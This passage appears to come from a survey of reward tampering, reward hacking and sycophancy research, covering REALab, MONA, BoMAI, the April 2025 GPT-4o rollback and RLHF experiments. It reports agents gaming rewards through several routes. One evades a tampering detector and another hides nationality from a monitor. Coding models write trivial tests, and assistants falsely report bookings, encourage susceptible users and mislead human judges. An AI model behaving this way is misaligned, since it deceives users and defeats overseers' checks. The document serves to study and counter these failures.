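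The policy gradient method also did well in 1,000 small random worlds, each with 10 states and 4 actions, where the corruption was larger than the rewards. An agent succeeded if it earned at least 80% of what its approver could earn. Agents succeeded in every world with decoupling and in 35% of them without it.

### Results in the room with the locked door

The main experiment in REALab is a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

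The approver was a program. Uesato and colleagues trained an agent on the same task with a reward it could not tamper with, then used that agent's estimates of how good each action was as the approval signal. They counted an episode as tampering if the number in the blocks was ever off by more than 10. The return is the total intended reward per episode.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
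|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of own action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of own action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. The agents that asked about their own actions collected apples and picked up any block they passed, but they didn't seek blocks out, because they optimized only for the next rating. The decoupled agents mostly walked past the blocks. The agent with the secure reward gained nothing by moving them, so its 6% rate probably reflects how often an agent disturbs them by accident.

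Most of the improvement over standard training came from the switch to approval, but the experimental set-up explains part of that gain. The approver was a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, so the agents trained on approval had a competent teacher that the standard agent lacked. Comparing approval agents with and without decoupling is fairer because both had the same teacher. Decoupling cut tampering by about two thirds with policy gradients and by about half with Q-learning.

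The results average only two training runs per method. Except for standard agents, tampering rates differed by less than 3% between runs, so the drop from 18% to 6% looks real. Returns differed by up to 1 between runs, so the policy gradient agents' returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are effectively the same.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling made no useful difference. The agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and their approver had learned to disapprove of tampering. The policy gradient agents tampered in 1% of episodes with or without decoupling, while the Q-learning agents tampered in 1% without it and 3% with it. Decoupling seems to matter mainly when the approver can't recognise tampering and the agent comes across opportunities to tamper on its normal route.

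### The detector that stopped working

Another approach is to keep the ordinary reward and penalise tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probability of tampering, using labelled examples of agents that did and did not tamper. They subtracted a larger penalty from the reward as this probability rose, and ended the episode if it exceeded 50%.

In a test beforehand, the detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it had not seen. It also reduced the tampering rate of the agent with the secure reward from 6% to 2%.

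But the detector had learned to recognize tampering from agents that had no reason to hide it, and an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it. Instead of carrying one block away, this agent spun between the two and moved each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode, and its overall tampering rate was no lower than the standard agent's.

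Such training can look successful from the outside because the alarms become rarer. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent, and combining detection with a method that removes the incentive to tamper. Outside a simulation, checking for tampering can itself be costly. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI trading firm that secretly alters the program that calculates its profits. The owners might think their assets were worth a million dollars when they would sell for ten, and they could find out only by selling everything.

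### When the corruption does not cancel

The next table shows the average answers under decoupled approval when tampering has a different effect or the owner judges it better or worse. The robot still works half the time and tampers half the time.

| Case | Work | Tampering | Robot learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering adds 10 to every answer | 6 | 5 | Work |
| Tampering replaces every answer with a 10 | 5.5 | 5 | Work |
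| Tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering | 1 | 5 | Tamper |
| Tampering adds 10 to every answer, and the owner wrongly gives tampering a 2 | 6 | 7 | Tamper |

**Corruption that depends on the question.** In the third case, tampering raises only its own score. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*. For example, a robot might give its owner a persuasive speech about the value of persuasive speeches. The owner would then rate speeches more highly, but not vacuuming. Asking the owner to rate an action separate from the one taken would not remove this difference.

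The result now depends on how often the robot tampers. If it tampers with probability q, the average answer about tampering is 10q, which exceeds the average for work only when q is above 0.1. A robot that rarely tampers at first would therefore learn to stop. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could be extended to cases like this, where self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

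They consider their assumption too strong for many real situations and say it doesn't strictly hold even in REALab. The blocks are still a favourable test, because they can shift all feedback by a constant but can't permanently raise the feedback for one particular action. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of the two papers online, one reader worried about relying on a handwritten model of which feedback is reliable. That concern applies here, because the proof covers only the kind of corruption the designers assumed.

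In the fourth case, the owner mistakes tampering for a repair and gives it a 2. The method removes the corruption, but the robot still learns the owner's mistake. Decoupling can make such mistakes more likely, because the owner has to imagine an action's consequences instead of watching them. People would find it easier to rate "go to the kitchen" than a command to a single motor, but larger actions leave more room for tampering within a single approved step.

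An accurate rating also depends on what the robot will do next. Starting to carry a tray of glasses to the table is a bad idea if the robot will drop them halfway. The simulated approver rated actions as if the agent would act well afterwards. Uesato and colleagues note that ratings should ideally reflect the agent's actual abilities, which change throughout training.

A very capable system could be limited mainly by its overseer's knowledge. *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* describes a hypothetical AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and considers a line of research its overseer has never heard of. The overseer can't tell whether that research is promising.

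**Lasting damage to the evaluator.** If the agent moves the base block, all later answers shift equally, and the agent can still learn from them. A person may change in ways that mislead the agent. Suppose the robot does something that permanently reverses its owner's preferences, so that work gets a 0 and tampering a 1. Decoupling gives the robot no incentive to cause this, but it could still happen by accident, and every later answer would then teach the robot to tamper.

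**Demand for human feedback.** The agents in Unlock Door trained for roughly 100 million steps and asked a question at each one. A person answering one question per second nonstop would need more than three years. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier approval-based methods that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple levels in Minecraft from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so training may be possible with far fewer answers. According to the essay on approval-directed agents, advanced AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations, far more than people could supply. A learned model of the overseer would have to give most of the answers, and the essay leaves open what happens when that model and the real overseer disagree.

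### Attempts with language models

A language model could easily sample two replies, send one to the user and have the other rated. Two later projects used related ideas with language models, but neither sampled a separate reply to be rated.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a model on school mathematics problems. In one version, they treated each line of reasoning as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 next lines, a second model trained on human corrections scored them, and the highest-scoring one became the next line of the solution. They then trained the first model to imitate these solutions. As with the robot that waits for a rating, each line got its score before it could affect anything.

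This version gave a wrong final answer on 12.9% of problems, compared with 12.7% for the best version whose scoring model had learned only from final answers. Judging each step therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on this task. The project describes decoupled approval as a particularly pure form of feedback on steps, and argues that such feedback removes the incentive to tamper. The experiment could not test that argument, because a model solving a word problem cannot influence its evaluator.

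*MONA* (2025) tested a method more closely related to decoupled approval, and the model found a way to cheat. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, so that the later decision would not depend on it. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would raise the score. They rated each rewritten application by giving it to a frozen model, one that no longer learns, and scoring that model's loan decision.

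The model being trained could not coordinate with a later version of itself, because the frozen model made the decision. Instead, it learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary. The frozen model responded to the tone, so its decisions still depended on nationality.

The score came from the consequences of the summary being judged, so the summary could influence its own score. This is not a failure of decoupled approval itself. *MONA* concludes that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer beforehand, not on how it turns out.

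## The blocked camera: rewarding each step by foreseen approval

The loan experiment is part of a larger project by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The project's main test of longer plans is Camera Dropbox, a small grid world where an agent can spoof its reward only by preparing several moves ahead. *MONA* uses this world to test the training method the paper is named after, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent learns only from the score for its current step (myopic optimisation), and an overseer bases part of that score on how useful the step looks for the rest of the task (non-myopic approval).

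### Two boxes, a hole and a camera

The four-by-four grid contains an agent, two boxes that the agent can push, and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera just outside the bottom right corner points along the bottom row towards the hole. The agent receives 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, so the episode ends as soon as the camera detects a box going in. Otherwise, the episode lasts 50 steps.

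To spoof the reward, the agent first pushes one box into the bottom row, where it blocks the camera's view. It pushes the other box into the hole unseen, then slides the blocking box along the row into the hole too. Apart from the step penalty, its observed reward is 2. The intended reward is 0, because the designers would award 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. The agent gets the extra reward by blocking the camera that would have stopped it, without directly altering the reward value it receives.

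### Cutting off later rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. This is how an agent learns to make a move that pays off ten steps afterwards, and also how it learns to block the camera. MONA removes that credit:

1. The agent acts in the world, and the training program records each step.
2. The program cuts the record into separate episodes of one step each.
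3. It adds the overseer's approval to the reward for each step.
4. The learning procedure makes each action more or less likely according to that step's score alone.

In state s, the agent therefore learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The household robot could still learn to fetch the vacuum cleaner, which leaves the rug as dirty as before, because its owner can see why that would help.

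A simplified game with two steps shows the difference. In the first step, the agent either lines up a box with the hole or pushes a box in front of the camera. In the second, it delivers one box if the camera can see the hole and two if it can't. Suppose the overseer has never thought of blocking the camera, and scores the first step by how well an agent that delivers a single box would do from there. Such an agent would earn 1 after lining up the box, but slightly less, say 0.95, after blocking the camera, because it would need five extra moves.

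| First step | Immediate reward | Later reward | Score in ordinary training | Approval | Score in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line up a box | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block the camera | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Ordinary training reinforces blocking the camera, whereas MONA reinforces lining up the box. The overseer only has to see no benefit in the move that prepares the spoof, even if it doesn't recognise the spoof itself. MONA removes the incentive to set up a spoof, but an agent can still learn to use one that is already available. For example, if the camera were already blocked by accident, MONA would reinforce delivering both boxes, because that reward is immediate.

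*MONA* uses the causal diagrams described earlier to prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for that step.

### How the horizon and the approval change the result

To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed the best policy for the intended reward; this policy delivers one box. They scored each move by how well the policy would do afterwards, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable judge. They also varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of upcoming steps whose rewards count. A horizon of 1 is pure MONA, and a horizon of 50 covers the whole episode, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. These agents used value iteration, which calculates the value of every position directly, without a neural network.

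With accurate approval, a horizon of 1 was enough for the agent to deliver a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where the spoof took few moves. With noisy approval, the agent often failed to deliver any box at a short horizon, and it needed a longer one to make up for the overseer's mistakes.

David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the podcast host Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked with noisy approval, and that he had expected the noise to do more damage. Worse approval raises the lower end of this range because the agent needs a longer horizon to do the task well, but the agent still needs the same number of steps to gain from the spoof.

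The upper limit on the horizon depends on how many steps the spoof takes. In a variant with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it spoofed. Outside a toy world, designers won't know how many steps the shortest spoof takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

An agent given no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the spoof better than an agent given very noisy approval. So in this world, the short horizon prevents most of the spoofing, and approval helps the agent solve the task despite that short horizon.

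A longer horizon does not always bring more reward, either. Suppose one path gives rewards of +1, −10 and +100 over three steps, and another gives −1, +10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that counts the first two compares −9 with +9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that counts all three takes the first path. For a similar reason, the researchers could not prove that a short horizon rules out every longer spoof. The first moves of a spoof might happen to bring reward early, and the agent could then find the rest.

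The researchers also trained neural networks in the same world, with ten runs for each method. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from their released data and ran new experiments in which the overseer was a learned model.

| Training | Episodes with the spoof | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
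| MONA, accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

An agent might avoid spoofing simply because it never discovers how. To rule this out, the researchers started one experiment with a network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch.

The accurate approval came from a policy that already solved the task, so the designers could have copied that policy instead. Heath's version is closer to a realistic overseer. Two small classifiers estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to a spoof, and approval was the first minus the second. Heath trained the best agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations once. An agent that rarely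 completes the task has few chances to spoof the reward, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### The same method with language models

In the first of two language-model experiments, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It received lower rewards in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

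Both models received the same feedback, so the difference came from cutting off later rewards. Filan asked why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests too, since they were also correct. Lindner thought that the grader, another language model, probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. Without that difference in scores, training would not have favored better tests, and the result would have depended on what the model tended to write before training.

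The second experiment used the loan task from the previous section, but with a monitor that scored each summary by whether it mentioned nationality, regardless of the eventual decision. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ordinarily trained model exceeded this limit without alerting the monitor, while the MONA model roughly reached it. Changing only the applicant's nationality greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's score but left the MONA model's about the same.

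### An agent whose episode ends at the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, describes BoMAI, an agent in a sealed room that also ignores later rewards, but only those after the current episode. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Once the operator presses the button to open the door, every remaining step of the episode earns 0.

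BoMAI can plan over the whole episode, and nobody has to approve its steps. It may follow plans that no person understands, as long as they produce reward before the door opens. It could spend an hour winning the operator's trust and then exploit it. MONA is meant to remove the incentive for this kind of preparation, but it does not confine the agent to a room.

Even if the room works perfectly, BoMAI might trick the operator into starting a process after leaving the room. That process would alter the memory cell where the computer stored the episode's rewards. If BoMAI takes its reward to be the number in that cell, the plan could seem worthwhile even though the change happens after the episode ends. If nobody has altered the memory before, past data cannot rule out that interpretation, as with Cohen's magic box and camera.

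The proposed remedy makes BoMAI treat a model of the world as less likely the more memory the model needs to work out what happens during an episode. To predict that outside events will affect the current rewards, a model must keep track of the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory. If this assumption holds, a severe enough penalty on memory makes it almost certain that BoMAI will eventually plan only with models that give it no reason to influence the outside world.

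The evidence for the assumption is modest. Among the better game-playing programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. The proof covers only BoMAI's eventual behaviour, and a later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still offers only informal arguments about how BoMAI behaves before then.

### Good plans that nobody foresees

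MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good plans if the overseer doesn't see the point of a plan's early steps. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have given it a low score.

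Filan doubted that this example shows much of a loss, because Lee thought hard about the move and commentators began to see its point once it was on the board. Some opening moves that Go programs discovered are better examples, because their merit may become clear only ten moves later. Filan suggested measuring the loss directly, by training a Go program with approval from another program as strong as a good amateur and seeing how far the trained program could surpass its overseer.

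The researchers prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn, an agent that optimises perfectly will earn at least as much as the expert. How much more it earns depends on how well the overseer can recognise good ideas that the overseer would not have had itself. Lindner was optimistic about this, having often recognised a student's research proposal as excellent without being able to come up with it. Even so, in 2025 the researchers advised developers to improve their monitoring before resorting to MONA, because they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

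### Approval that follows results

A more far-sighted overseer can approve of more good plans, but may also approve of the spoof. Suppose the overseer in the two-step game consults a forecaster, who correctly predicts that blocking the camera leads to a reward of 2 but doesn't explain why. The approval for blocking is now 2, and MONA reinforces it just as ordinary training does. *MONA* describes a similar risk with a prediction market in the loan task. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing where the score came from.

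An overseer who doesn't foresee the extra reward has no reason to approve the preparation, and one who understands the whole scheme will reject it. Filan pointed out that the dangerous case is an overseer who foresees the reward but not how the agent will get it. Lindner considered this case less likely than the other two, but accepted that a prediction market could produce it.

The noise in the camera world doesn't test for this problem, because random errors are as likely to lower the score for blocking the camera as to raise it. An overseer who consistently overrated such moves would be more dangerous. Lindner called it an open question whether real overseers have such a bias.

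### Spoofs that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent spoofs that take only one step. In the programming task, models sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, which the researchers discouraged with a separate penalty for long programs. An action that corrupts its own rating would also be rewarded immediately. Decoupled approval guards against some cases of this by asking for feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes, whereas MONA uses a rating of the action taken.

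Shorter steps leave less room for such spoofs, but the overseer has to make more judgements and the agent contributes less of the planning. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

As Lindner noted, developers who train chat assistants on ratings of single replies already use something close to MONA. Such training gives an assistant little reason to prepare a spoof over several turns, but it can still reward a reply that wins approval by flattering the user.

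## The thumbs-up button in chat assistants

ChatGPT lets its users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 its developer, OpenAI, released a version of the GPT-4o model trained partly on these ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines as a tendency to affirm what a user thinks even when this conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. Users press the button freely and the model does not tamper with it or the signal it sends, so the weak point is the users' judgement of the reply.

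### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rewards its models for several things, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it did not compare the update with a version that lacked only the thumbs data, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

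The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication, it congratulated them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

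None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results, which included the rate of thumbs-up ratings in the user trial. A model that has learned to win ratings by flattery will also do well in a trial that counts ratings, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy.

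OpenAI then promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user trials look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model first. In a shorter note a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), OpenAI's safety documentation for its next major model, GPT-5, describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

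### How ratings teach a model to agree

Developers usually train chat assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it from changing too much from its original behaviour.

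Shapira and colleagues study an idealised version of this process. If π₀ is the original model, r the learned reward and β the strength of the training, the trained model π gives a reply y to a message x with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

Training therefore only reweights replies the model could already write. Suppose a user states something false, and 30% of the original model's replies agree with it. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons, which is odds of 11 to 9. In the standard model of such comparisons, this gives agreement a reward advantage of ln(11/9), or about 0.2. If all agreeing replies share that advantage, each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds of agreement by 11/9.

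| Strength of training, β | Replies that agree with the false statement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

Raters showed a 55% preference for this behavior, but the model now produces it 96% of the time. This does not require a plan or any representation of the rater. The model repeats what came before a reward, as did the robot that learned to bump its head against a wall.

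Real replies vary in quality, so if a few agreeing replies score extremely well, strong training may favour agreement even though corrections score better on average. But if the model almost never agrees with false statements at the start, training has little agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues measured real reward models and found that a bias towards agreement was common and predicted which way the trained model would drift.

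Hiring more raters removes random errors but leaves any bias that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may be biased in the same direction, so checking whether they agree will not expose the bias.

### The two users in a hundred

Users usually reveal more about themselves to a model in conversation than paid raters do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from user ratings when it has this information. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained it to write more replies like the ones with a thumbs-up and fewer like the ones with a thumbs-down. Conversations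 lasted only one or two exchanges.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to report a successful booking. In another, it advised people who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and who rewarded encouragement. It learned to encourage them, and sometimes explained how to act on the temptation.

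Most people who ask for such advice would presumably not reward encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with only a small minority of users who would. They wrote a background description of each user that hinted at how easily that user could be led. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and give proper advice to everyone else.

Giving everyone honest advice pleases 98 out of 100 users and giving everyone encouragement pleases 2, while a model that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 100 by giving each group the response it prefers. The model did not need an explicit statement that a user was gullible, because it also learned to use other differences between the groups.

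To see whether the model was manipulating users deliberately, Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before each reply. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often proposed to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit. This is weak evidence that the manipulation was deliberate, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, and the model had learned the behaviour without writing any reasoning during training.

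Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. However, no real users took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but it does not measure how many real users do so.

### Wrong answers that judges accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used people as judges. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, while another wrote short programs. For each task, judges evaluated the model's responses to 250 problems both before and after RLHF. The 35 judges of the story questions had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Judges earned more for correct judgements.

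Wen and colleagues trained the story model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because the students tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
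|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The story model got better at inventing statistics and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness does not explain their mistakes.

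Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll disputed the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). Carroll had also co-led the experiment with simulated users. The three accept that ratings can reward misleading replies, but they object to the disputed study's set-up. The training code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the story. Under these conditions, a model can still learn to sound convincing even though it cannot learn to answer correctly.

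The researchers reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, and the reward still did not rise at its expense. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it can't be the only reason the original model became more misleading. They did not repeat the study with human judges.

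Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that many developers have to cut long texts, and that a reward model without the story imitates a person with no time to read it. This fairly describes some human supervision, but it narrows the finding. People did accept more wrong answers from these models, but it remains uncertain how much ordinary RLHF would have the same effect when the model has enough information to do the task. The criticism applies less to the programming result, since only about a third of the problems were cut off. The critics would be somewhat surprised if their objections explained most of the effect there.

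### Is swaying a rater tampering?

A flattering reply could count as gaming if the user's preference for agreement is a flaw in the scoring rule, or as tampering if the user is part of the process that produces the signal.

Everitt and Hutter would say that a social media algorithm meant to serve useful content is tampering if it sways its users' emotions to get more likes. Kumar and colleagues take the same view of an assistant that influences its user's later feedback. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour in their experiment "feedback gaming", but say it can be seen as a form of feedback tampering.

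One way to tell gaming from tampering is to ask whether the reply changes the standard by which the user judges. Agreeing with a user who already enjoys agreement leaves that standard unchanged, so it is closer to gaming. Gradually persuading a user to value agreement over accuracy is closer to tampering because it changes the standard. The false booking report leaves the user's judgment sound but gives them false information, much like a photograph in front of a robot's camera.

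The classification affects the remedy here too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests that developers may have to protect the feedback that trains a reward model as well as make the model more accurate. If an assistant wins a user over, a reward model that perfectly predicts the user's approval would still reward the assistant for doing so. Flattery and tampering with reward may also be connected in training, since in one experiment a model that first learned to flatter later edited its own reward code in rare cases.

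### Which version of the user counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is hard to define an obvious goal for an assistant, which is to do what its user would have wanted without its influence. In the paper's example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier request or her present one. If it maximises her satisfaction, it might do best by soothing her worries about her health, so that she is content to eat badly. Hibbard's machine that learned from smiles had the same flaw, because it could gain by making people easier to please.

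In one formal model, a person's state of mind determines how they rate each action, and the assistant's actions can change that state of mind. For example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a believer who rates each showing at +100. The total rating for three showings therefore depends on whether the model uses the ratings of Bob before or after he changes, or some combination of the two.

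| Whose ratings count | Total | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | If he had started out as a believer, the assistant would keep him one |
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 | Changing him pays off if the assistant looks far enough ahead |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | Changing him pays off even over a single step |

The first row is less safe than it looks, because original wishes can also lead people into situations they hate. Another character, Derek, dreams of being a poet but would be miserable as one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

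Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find a flaw in each. One uses the views the person would have developed without the assistant, so the assistant would not try to help them improve on those views. The most cautious rule allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no assistant, which leaves the assistant nothing to do in Bob's case.

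The ratings alone don't determine which rule is right. If the assistant taught mathematics to someone who disliked it at first and later loved it, the ratings could be identical to Bob's, but many people would welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that resolves such cases.

### Less weight, later ratings and assisted judges

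A developer can give thumbs ratings less weight to discourage flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.5 above a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the flattering reply 1 higher. If the thumbs data has weight w, the flattering reply gets the higher combined reward when w exceeds 0.5. Lowering the weight works here only because the main signal penalises flattery, and in practice the developer doesn't know the threshold. It also discards useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, according to OpenAI.

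Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective correction, a penalty for agreeing with false statements that is just large enough to prevent training from increasing sycophancy. In the earlier example, the penalty would be about 0.2. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false statements, and the penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy already in the original model.

Asking users for ratings later can expose lies and other harms that take time to appear. For example, a user might give a thumbs-up to a booking assistant that falsely claims to have bought a ticket, but not after arriving at the airport without one. Carroll and colleagues give the similar example of clickbait, which attracts users' attention at first but eventually makes them trust the recommendation system less.

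But with hindsight feedback, Bob gives his rating as the person he is at the end, so any lasting influence on him is rewarded. Uesato and colleagues argue for the opposite approach, in which users rate single actions instead of their overall satisfaction, so that changing what a user wants later earns no reward. This reduces the incentive to change people, while later ratings reduce the incentive to deceive them about facts they will later learn. Training for short-term reward is not enough on its own, since the booking assistant learned to lie in conversations of at most two exchanges.

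Wen and colleagues list several ways a model could help a human judge: splitting the task into parts, writing tests, pointing out errors, or debating another model. They note that most of the studies they cite had not tried these methods on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here.

Williams and colleagues tried using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with the power to veto training data. It read each conversation and removed the ones it considered harmful. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking task the assistant switched from lying about bookings to raising doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather at the destination. The judge was good at spotting open encouragement of drug use but often missed this kind of steering.

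In the same study, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the advice setting. But it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

### Testing for sycophancy before release

Training on user ratings often left the models' scores on standard sycophancy tests unchanged, even without the added safety examples. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. A general test is unlikely to contain the kind of user a model has learned to target. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those in training, which outside testers usually can't do.

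Tests also go out of date. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran SycophancyEval, a set of tests from 2023, on four recent models, each prompted in two ways, and 22 of the 24 sycophancy rates were zero. It then tested one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, on ELEPHANT, a newer test of whether a model protects a user's self-image. With ordinary prompting, the model accepted the user's framing of a personal conflict in five of ten cases. The samples are small, but the results suggest that models have stopped making the errors in the old test but are still sycophantic in other ways.

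Measured rates of sycophancy also depend on which changes of answer the tester counts. SycEval, a 2025 test in which a user disputes the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions, found an overall sycophancy rate of 58% across versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. That figure includes cases where the model changed a wrong answer to the right one, which is often what a user would want. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same test but focuses on changes from right to wrong.

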